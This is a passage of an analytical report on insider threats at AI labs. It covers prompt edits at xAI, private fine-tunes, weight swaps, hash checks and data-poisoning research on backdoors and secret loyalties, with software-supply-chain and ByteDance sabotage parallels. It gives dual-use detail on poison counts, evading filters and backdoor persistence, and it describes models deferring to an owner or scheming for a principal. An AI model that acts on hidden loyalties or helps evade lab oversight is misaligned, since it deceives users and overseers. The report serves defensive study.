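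Other weaknesses carry over to labs more directly. Barksdale and Alzabarah both had wide access because they kept systems running, and frontier labs need such people too. Permissions can also outlast the need for them. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have kept his access to user profiles from an earlier arrangement, and Schulte used a session he had opened before he lost his rights. Uber had too few people to follow up its alerts, and a lab whose staff read about one flagged transcript in 2,000 has a similar problem.

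The ByteDance case raises a harder problem because the people who abused their access were responsible for catching misconduct by others. The staff who run a lab's monitoring likewise have reason to open other people's transcripts, and some can presumably change what the monitors flag. If one of them were in Ruben's position, a log review by the same team would be a poor safeguard.

Some of the ways the older cases were exposed would not work on Ruben. Intelligence officials could warn Twitter because they knew of Alzabarah's dealings with Saudi agents, whereas Ruben works for himself and has no handler. A journalist would need a source who knew what Ruben was doing. A colleague who wondered why 30 agents were running in his name overnight might be the most likely person to expose him. But only one case in the table came to light through a colleague, and she had first heard about it from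 a victim.

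## Changing the model that users are served

As long as Ruben only runs a model for himself, everyone else still gets the version the lab approved. But he can also change what they get without touching the main training run. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt. Fine-tuning a private copy takes more work, and it affects nobody else until he replaces the approved model with that copy.

### Editing the system prompt

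A system prompt is ordinary text, so an insider can change it without retraining the model. They need permission to edit the file and deploy the new version. The edit takes effect almost immediately, and a colleague can reverse it just as fast. It affects only the products that use that prompt, and business customers who build software on a model usually write their own prompts.

An edit to a system prompt normally leaves a record inside the lab of the old and new text, the time and the account that made the change. People outside the lab may also see the text, because users can often get a model to repeat its system prompt. That is how the public learned of an edit at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2025.

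xAI had just released Grok 3, which told some users that Musk was the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, his social network. A user called Wyatt Walls then posted screenshots of Grok's instructions, which VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reproduced. One of them was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said the company reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed a former OpenAI employee who thought the change would help, hadn't asked anyone to confirm it, and supposedly hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved. *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025) adds that reviewers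 reportedly missed the edit before a larger update. So the employee may have skipped a check, the check may have failed, or both.

Babuschkin argued that the episode showed the value of keeping prompts open. It did, but the same prompt included an instruction never to display it, which he said was only meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. The account began bringing up the far-right claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide, whatever people asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists cases where people had asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to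 document the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The problem lasted a few hours.

Grok's statements did not help identify the cause. In several replies it claimed to have been instructed to treat the genocide as real, but when CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the idea, it answered no.

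xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one had got around it. xAI didn't identify the person. Nor did it explain how one person could have such access without anyone noticing, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out. The company later attributed another answer to the same edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. In that answer, Grok had expressed doubt that the Nazis killed six million Jews.

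VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's promise of three measures. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review. It would also set up a team on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

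The published prompts soon proved incomplete. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI openly told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Another new instruction told it to assume that some information from the media was biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed a 7 July software update that it said had accidentally brought back old instructions for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

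One sentence that xAI quoted from those old instructions had never appeared in its published prompts. The programmer Simon Willison pointed this out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, adding that the company updated the public collection by hand. He suggested making it update automatically whenever a new prompt went into service. Until then, outsiders couldn't be sure that Grok was using the prompts xAI had posted.

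The May edit was discovered within hours because it was crude. If Ruben instead added a sentence asking the model to be a little kinder about one company, the change would be harder to notice, because most conversations would never mention that company. Somebody might still find the sentence by reading the prompt.

### Why Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and users quickly noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, bought a subscription and reproduced the behaviour at the first attempt. He asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The reasoning that Grok displayed included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject. It then answered "Israel".

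Other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and American immigration policy. A question about the best type of mango didn't trigger one, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

Grok often searched for Musk's opinion when a question asked for its own. Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk, though an instruction to consult him would have been the simplest explanation. Willison's best guess was that Grok did this because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI.

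The wording of the question affected Grok's answer. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. Another user reported a run in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". This pattern fits Willison's guess fairly well, because someone who wanted to spread Musk's views would probably have wanted them in the answers to both versions.

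xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis, and had already said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the prompt and the displayed reasoning, which wouldn't necessarily show whether somebody had trained Grok to defer to Musk. The Decoder had raised a similar doubt about a change in April, when Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation. xAI said the prompt hadn't changed, but The Decoder suspected other methods, such as fine-tuning. When someone called for openness about such methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

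*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4. The paper distinguishes secret loyalties from overt ones, such as those a company states in a public document about how its model should behave. Grok 4's behavior was neither fully secret nor fully overt, because xAI had not disclosed it but anyone could see it in the displayed reasoning.

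### Unauthorised edit, owner's instruction or unplanned tendency

Tampering, official policy and accidents of training could all produce the same chatbot answers. If a chatbot describes one company a little too favorably, an employee may have tampered with it, the chatbot's owner may have ordered the change, or the bias may have arisen unintentionally in training.

If a model that has been in service for months suddenly behaves differently, somebody has probably changed the model or its system prompt. A habit present from release is more likely to come from training, though that training may have been deliberate. Reading the system prompt can confirm that it contains an instruction, but finding none doesn't rule out fine-tuning.

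Examining the model can't reveal whether a prompt edit was unauthorised or ordered by the owner, because the same sentence has the same effect whoever approved it. Only the lab's records of who made and approved the change can settle the question. In February and May 2025, outsiders had little evidence beyond xAI's own statements. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that some had suspected since soon after Grok's launch that Musk or his lieutenants were interfering with its answers. Grok has contradicted Musk many times, including on immigration, but this shows at most that any interference was incomplete.

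A change to a model can be just as hard for users to detect when the company orders it as when a rogue employee makes it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier models, such as designing AI chips, and did not tell the users affected. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card (a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests), according to which Anthropic could modify the prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations as it ran, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which typically trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the main ones unchanged. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

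Researchers protested within hours. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Such requests now go to an older Opus model, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

People learned of the policy because Anthropic had written it down, not from noticing worse answers, although they had only had the model for a few hours. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that a researcher could never have known whether a particular request was affected, and so couldn't have reported mistakes. After the reversal, a reader commented that they had been moved to Opus while checking the mathematics in a paper, and that its work was good enough that they wouldn't have known without the notice.

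In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued over a decision allegedly made by the owner of xAI, which is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the Virginia lawsuit claims that Musk led a decision to base a strategy on sexual content, and that the companies stripped standard safeguards from Grok to attract users. These are allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that users never see.

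The distinction matters most when the insider is a senior executive. Ruben breaks his employer's rules if he slips a sentence into the prompt, but if the chief executive orders the same sentence, it may count as company policy unless the company has rules that bind the chief executive too.

### Fine-tuning a private copy

Ruben's job on the post-training team gives him the checkpoint, examples and chips he needs to make a private version of a model, and the computing is surprisingly cheap.

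Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where parameters are the model's weights and an operation is a single multiplication or addition. For each token, training uses roughly two operations per weight to process the token and four more to work out how to adjust the weight. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only these active parameters count.

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and a dataset of 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels:

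6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 operations

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours. A model of this size may not fit into one chip's memory during training, but eight chips, each running at the same speed, would finish in about half an hour. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the computing costs about $13 either way.

The private use described earlier takes about as much computing as the fine-tune. Ruben's 30 agents generate about 35 million tokens in a night. Generating text takes only two operations per weight for each token, so a model of the same size would need about 7 × 10^18 operations. Pre-training that model on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that Banerjee and Aarne use, would take 200,000 times as much computing as the fine-tune. A lab could easily overlook half an hour of computing on eight chips, but would have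 trouble missing an unauthorised pre-training run.

The estimate leaves out any failed attempts and the work of preparing examples. Even ten attempts would take less than two days on one chip.

Ruben can already run a helpful-only model and tell it what he wants, so he probably wouldn't fine-tune a copy for a single question. A fine-tuned copy is more useful for work he wants to repeat, because he can train it on thousands of examples, too many to fit into a prompt. It could learn how he picks shares, or learn to put his profits ahead of the interests of anyone else who asks it for advice. It would then behave that way without any instruction from him.

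An insider with political aims might train a copy of a model to argue for one candidate in the style of many different voters. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about executives. They write that a chief executive could use a subverted model to automate campaigns to influence policy and public debate, or to deploy agents that put his interests ahead of the public's.

A private fine-tune leaves more evidence than a prompt edit, though all of it is inside the lab. The scheduler has a record of the training job, and at Anthropic there should also be an approved request for access to the weights. The new weights are also in the lab's storage, where 100 billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, though parameter-efficient fine-tuning can produce a much smaller file.

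The dataset is the most revealing item, because a colleague who opened it would find many examples favouring Ruben's shares and could see what the copy is for. But post-training engineers start fine-tuning jobs all the time, so nobody has an obvious reason to open the dataset for this one.

### Swapping the copy into service

To affect the public, Ruben has to get his copy onto the servers that answer users' requests. He needs permission to replace the files these servers load or to change the setting that determines which version they use. His post-training job may not give him either permission, so he might need someone on the release staff to help him or to approve a release without looking closely.

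A swap may still be the easiest attack available to an insider. Tom Davidson takes this view in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note published in January. He thinks a swap could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack, because poisoned examples have to survive filtering, have the intended effect and escape later tests. With a swap, the insider can train the copy directly to do what he wants and deploy it without the tests that the approved model had to pass. Davidson also counts replacing the prompt as a kind of swap.

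Davidson guesses that frontier labs don't reliably prevent swaps today, but he gives no evidence about any particular lab. The Grok edits are some evidence that he is right about prompts, but weaker evidence about weights, which labs may guard more closely.

A swap is also easier to undo than poisoning. The lab still has the approved model and can restore it within hours of discovering the swap. Even if nobody notices, the next release will replace the insider's copy unless he repeats the swap.

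Labs can detect a swap by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different code. When the lab approves a model, it records the hash of the weights. Later it computes the hash of the weights on the public servers and compares the two. A match shows that the servers hold the approved weights, while a mismatch has to be explained.

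Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this check periodically, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. Without such a channel, the result is only as trustworthy as the staff who control the servers and the reference. They also want more than one person to authorise each release, and someone independent to verify that the released model matches the authorised checkpoint. Hashes are much less useful during training, because the weights keep changing and so there is no stable reference.

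A hash covers only the file it was computed from. A hash check of the weights would have missed every known edit to Grok's prompt. It would also have missed Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 if the company had applied them through the prompt or through extra weights in a separate file. To know what users are getting, a lab would have to check the prompt, any added weights, the filters and the software that combines them.

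A complete match shows that users are getting the model the lab approved, but the lab may have been wrong to approve it. If Ruben had slipped his examples into the official training data months earlier, the lab would have computed its reference hash from the tampered weights, and every later check would have confirmed that users were getting those weights.

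## Planting a backdoor or hidden loyalty through training data

Poisoning the official training data is slower than a model swap and less certain to work, but it is harder to undo because the fault is in the approved model itself. The lab would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the poisoned examples and redo all the later training.

### How poisoned examples change a model

In pre-training and much of fine-tuning, the model predicts the next token in a piece of text. The training software compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. A single example usually has almost no lasting effect. But if hundreds of examples pair the same odd phrase with the same response, the adjustments add up, and the model starts giving that response whenever the phrase appears.

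The rest of the data does little to correct this, because ordinary text hardly ever contains the phrase. For the same reason, the model's scores on ordinary tests barely change. Poisoning is probably harder when the subject is common. Ruben wants the next public model to describe one company a little too favourably, but if the company is well known, the model will have trained on thousands of honest articles about it before it gets to his examples.

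### What an insider can do that an outsider cannot

An outsider who plants text on the web can't be sure that a lab will collect it, that it will pass the filters or that it will have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray", but it sometimes works. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. In 2025 the text let users get around the model's safeguards.

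Ruben has to guess much less. He can find out what the filters remove, and he knows which examples reach the model, at what stage and in what format. He can also load the next checkpoint and see whether his examples worked. Banerjee and Aarne think labs probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because labs expect attacks from outside and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

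The insider is also more likely to be caught than an outsider who uses an anonymous web page. A post-training dataset is small enough for colleagues to read a fair part of it, and the lab may have a record of who added what.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could also join the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than the practicality of poisoning the web.

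### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if what it says or does advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Grok 4's habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions would therefore not count if xAI's explanation is right.

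The paper places secret loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to a model that continually judges for itself whether the moment is right. Action breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model thinks would help. Four versions of a model that Ruben might plant show the extremes:

| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
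|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | After a code word, it prints a particular sentence | After a code word, it does whatever it judges would help Ruben |
| **Many situations** | It recommends the same share to everyone who asks about investing | It looks for ways to help Ruben in every conversation |

The classic backdoor belongs in the top left and the most worrying kind of loyalty in the bottom right. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "secret loyalty" for models that need no trigger, whereas Kwon and colleagues also include models that serve their principal only when triggered. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger created an intermediate case by training models to favour a principal only under specific conditions.

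A fixed backdoor needs only one association between a trigger and a response. To serve a principal with any judgement, a model also needs information about who the principal is and what they want. Any frontier model already has this information about a head of government or a famous company. It has none about Ruben, so his training examples would have to supply it, and they would probably have to include his name or something else that identifies him.

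Banerjee and Aarne think the same poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias might lead a more capable one to scheme on the attacker's behalf.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would protect large models, because they train on so much text that even 0.1% of it is an enormous amount to plant.

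Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's writing by more than 50.

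The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest models, even though they had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

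The fine-tuning experiments are closer to Ruben's job. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor, whose success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The model still refused when the trigger was absent. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. A lab therefore can't count on a large, clean dataset to stop a few bad examples from creating a backdoor.

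Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, though, and of little use to most attackers. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says the result concerns simple, low-stakes backdoors. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more data.

### How accurate a filter would have to be

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to work out how much poison an attacker would need if the lab filtered its data. They assume 1,150 tokens per document:

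250 × 1,150 = 287,500 tokens

A filter that removes 99.9% of the poison lets through one token in every thousand, so the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much:

287,500 × 1,000 = 287.5 million tokens

For a model with five trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens of training data, that is still a tiny share:

287.5 million ÷ 100 trillion ≈ 0.00029%

If the filter removes only 99%, the attacker needs about 29 million tokens, or 0.000029%. Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per document, which would raise the figure for the better filter to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%.

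The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times as large as the largest one tested, with nearly 400 times as much training data. The experiments covered only about a 20-fold range of model sizes. The calculation also uses the number of documents needed to make a model produce gibberish. It treats each document as having the same small chance of slipping through, but 250,000 documents that all teach the same thing might be easier to notice together than one at a time.

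Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never removes harmless text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If it wrongly removed 1% of the data, the lab would lose a trillion harmless tokens, about 3,500 for every poisoned one. This loss gives labs a strong reason to use a more lenient filter.

The thousandfold increase applies to someone who can't see the filter. Planting 250,000 documents where a lab will collect them is a lot of work for an outsider, even if they are a tiny part of the training data. An insider who can add examples after the filtering, or who knows what the filter misses, might need only the original few hundred.

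### Whether a backdoor survives later training

An outsider's poisoned data enters during pre-training, so the backdoor it creates has to survive post-training. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models, and the backdoors survived the safety training that followed. According to Souly and colleagues, larger models were more likely to keep them. Ruben could use a similar method in post-training, so the finding is more directly relevant to insiders than to people who plant text on the web.

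Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then post-trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and another was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which might already be on a victim's computer without the attacker putting it there.

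The researchers let each agent try every task 32 times, and counted a success if it issued the malicious command at least once. These were the success rates of their most effective poison after all the post-training:

| Weights in the model | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests. The rise with model size is worrying because frontier models are far larger than any of these. But Hu and colleagues haven't tested models of that size, and they planted only a fixed command, not behaviour that adapts to the situation.

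Hu and colleagues also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the data, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues, the backdoor survived but seldom worked. In a single training run, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of tasks with the rare string. That might still satisfy an attacker with millions of potential victims, but it would not satisfy one who needs a particular agent to obey.

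Later fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from an agent either. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that it erased some backdoors, weakened others and left the rest in place. Ruben can improve his chances by adding his examples late, when the model has less training left.

### Data that does not show what it teaches

In the simplest attacks, a person who reads the poisoned examples can see both the trigger and the response. Other experiments have changed models with data that contains no visible sign of the change.

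Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect called subliminal learning. They gave one model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists picked up the same trait, though the numbers had nothing to do with it. Banerjee and Aarne note that this works only if both models started from the same base model. That restriction hinders outsiders more than a lab's own staff, who have the base model and often train models on text that other models wrote.

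Training on narrow examples can also change a model's behaviour much more broadly. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names from an 1838 book, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. The same researchers created what they call inductive backdoors. According to Banerjee and Aarne, neither the trigger nor the behaviour has to appear in the training data, because the model infers both from related examples. Searching such a dataset for a suspicious phrase would not help. Banerjee and Aarne also report that some poisoned data has passed a filter that had an exact description of the attack.

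### When clean data strengthens the poison

Ruben's examples would be a small part of a large, mostly honest dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the honest data strengthens the effect of such examples rather than diluting it, as one might expect. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the honest data made no difference.

Researchers told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. The sequences contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number sequences written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the Michael sequences alone had no such effect,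 and using 20 times as many of them produced at most 4% German answers.

The same thing happened with a more harmful trait. The researchers trained a model on examples of a model gaming the way its work was graded, under a system prompt that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate hardly changed.

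Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data removes an ambiguity. If every number sequence comes with both Michael's name and the hidden trait, training can link the trait to number sequences in general, and the link then has no effect in ordinary conversation. Sequences without the name or the trait show that number sequences aren't the cause, which leaves the name. The researchers express this in a simple statistical model. When the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones, the share of the trait that the trained model shows is:

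L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% with no clean data and about 76% with 100,000 clean examples. The researchers chose these constants to illustrate the pattern, so the rough match with the German experiment doesn't confirm the explanation.

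The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and general instruction data often had little or no effect. It also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 for Qwen3-8B in the German experiment. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, and they tested fine-tuning but not the pre-training of language models. Even so, a lab that checked a suspicious batch of data by training a test model on that batch alone could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

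### Obstacles to planting a real loyalty

Experiments so far have mostly planted fixed responses, preferences and styles. Training a model to pursue somebody's interests with judgement is more ambitious. Hu and colleagues consider it an open question whether behaviour that goes beyond a memorised string can last as well. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* discusses several things that could go wrong for the attacker.

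Training may produce a broader change than the attacker wanted. In one well-known experiment, models fine-tuned on insecure code began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. The essay describes a hypothetical attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea's leader discreetly but gets one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which people would soon notice. Ruben has a similar problem. When Clarke and colleagues trained a small model on risky financial advice, it gave misaligned responses to every kind of prompt. In a variant with a trigger, the misalignment appeared only when the trigger was present, so an unintended side effect can also stay hidden.

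According to the essay itself, this probably won't stop attackers, because in two experiments, one of them by Lamerton and Roger, the planted loyalty didn't spread beyond what the researchers intended. But both experiments planted something fairly narrow, so they provide little evidence about a loyalty meant to guide a model in every situation.

Later training may also erase the loyalty. If an attacker plants it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, it has to survive three more months of legitimate training. According to the essay, the attacker must therefore also train the model to resist being changed. Fixed backdoors have survived later training without that resistance, probably because the training never involved their triggers. A loyalty that affects every conversation doesn't have that protection, since post-training covers ordinary conversations extensively. The attacker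 could wait until the end of training to plant the loyalty, but labs keep updating their models after release.

Further training can also make a loyalty more flexible. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* describes training that widened the range of actions one small model took for its principal, though the training was designed to do that.

Finally, the attacker needs to know whether the attempt worked. A fixed backdoor is easy for the attacker to test by typing the trigger, which nobody else knows. A broad loyalty has no trigger, so the attacker has to put the model in realistic situations and judge whether it favours the principal. A model that hides its loyalty well may also hide it from the attacker. If the attacker finds a reliable test, the lab might find it too. Ruben would also have to run his tests on the lab's servers, which would leave transcripts of him asking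 one model after another about the same shares.

According to the essay, all this would probably be too difficult for a single researcher without a lot of help from AI, and an attacker would probably hand the work to an automated AI researcher. Ruben's helpful-only model would be unlikely to refuse, but he would have to explain in plain language what he wanted, and his explanation would be in the transcript.

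## What compromised software builds show about tampering with model training

Software companies faced this kind of problem long before AI labs did. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read, but a computer runs a different file, which a program called a compiler produces by translating the source code into instructions for the chip. The compiler is one part of a build pipeline, the automated steps that fetch the source code, add libraries that other people wrote, run the compiler and package the result for release.

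Companies look for tampering mainly by having engineers review each other's changes to the source code. Someone who alters the build pipeline can avoid this review by adding extra code to the released program without changing the source. An expert can still examine the program itself, but this is slow because compiling usually removes the names and comments that make source code understandable.

### Clean source code, tampered programs

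In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described a version of this attack that leaves no trace in the source code. He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then restore the original source code, and every later compiler built from it would still contain both alterations.

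Ken Thompson planted a self-reproducing backdoor in a compiler his colleagues used, according to thaliaarchi's notes in *Trusting Trust*. A bug in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and someone in another department noticed.

The best-known modern case is the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had access to the company's systems by September 2019. In early 2020 they put a program on its build server that swapped in a tampered source file while Orion compiled, then restored the original. SolarWinds digitally signed the result, so customers had good reason to trust it. Up to 18,000 of them installed the tampered updates, which SolarWinds began distributing in March 2020.

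The compromise lasted until December, when the security company FireEye, itself a customer, investigated a break-in on its own network. FireEye had become suspicious because somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account.

The attacker in the XZ Utils case became an insider before tampering with the software. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most Linux systems include, and one overworked volunteer maintained it. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to accept more help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases. The releases of February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could give the attacker control of some servers. The script that activated the backdoor was in the release archives but not in the public source code repository.

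Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing database software when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the first tampered release. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the tampered code in their main versions.

People found each of these backdoors after noticing a small side effect that a more careful attacker might have avoided. Nobody found any of them by reviewing source code.

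### The intern who disrupted training at ByteDance

The closest known parallel inside an AI developer occurred at ByteDance. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted code in the company's training systems, affecting 8,000 chips and costing as much as $10 million. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). But it said the rumours seriously exaggerated the damage, and denied any effect on its commercial projects or large models.

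The company sued him in Beijing that November for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode, it alleged that he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were shared out. He repeatedly denied involvement.

凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the technology desk of a Chinese news site, identifies the intern as Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University. It reports that within weeks of the lawsuit, a paper with Tian as first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to the article, the court later ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. The article also says he forfeited his internship pay, whereas Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to that pay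 plus some of the company's legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026.

By then Tian had admitted part of it. In a podcast released on 12 October, he said he had stopped or frozen another intern's programs about five times over about ten days, using a program GPT wrote for him. He claimed that the other intern had been taking colleagues' chips and shutting down their jobs, and that managers had done nothing. He denied wanting the chips for himself.

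Former colleagues responded within a day with a long report describing far more elaborate sabotage. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises the report but warns that it is one side's account and that Tian had not yet answered it. According to the report, the sabotage ran from March to July 2024. It first targeted LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 chips, and then Goku, a much larger video-generation project that ran on about 100 machines.

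According to the report, Tian altered the software that the training jobs depended on, including PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks. The faults appeared rarely and seemingly at random. One machine in a hundred would malfunction, then work correctly when engineers tested it alone. Some of the changes kept the figures on the monitoring screens looking normal. At the worst point, Goku's training ran for only two or three hours between failures. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause, and Tian attended the meetings where they discussed what to check next.

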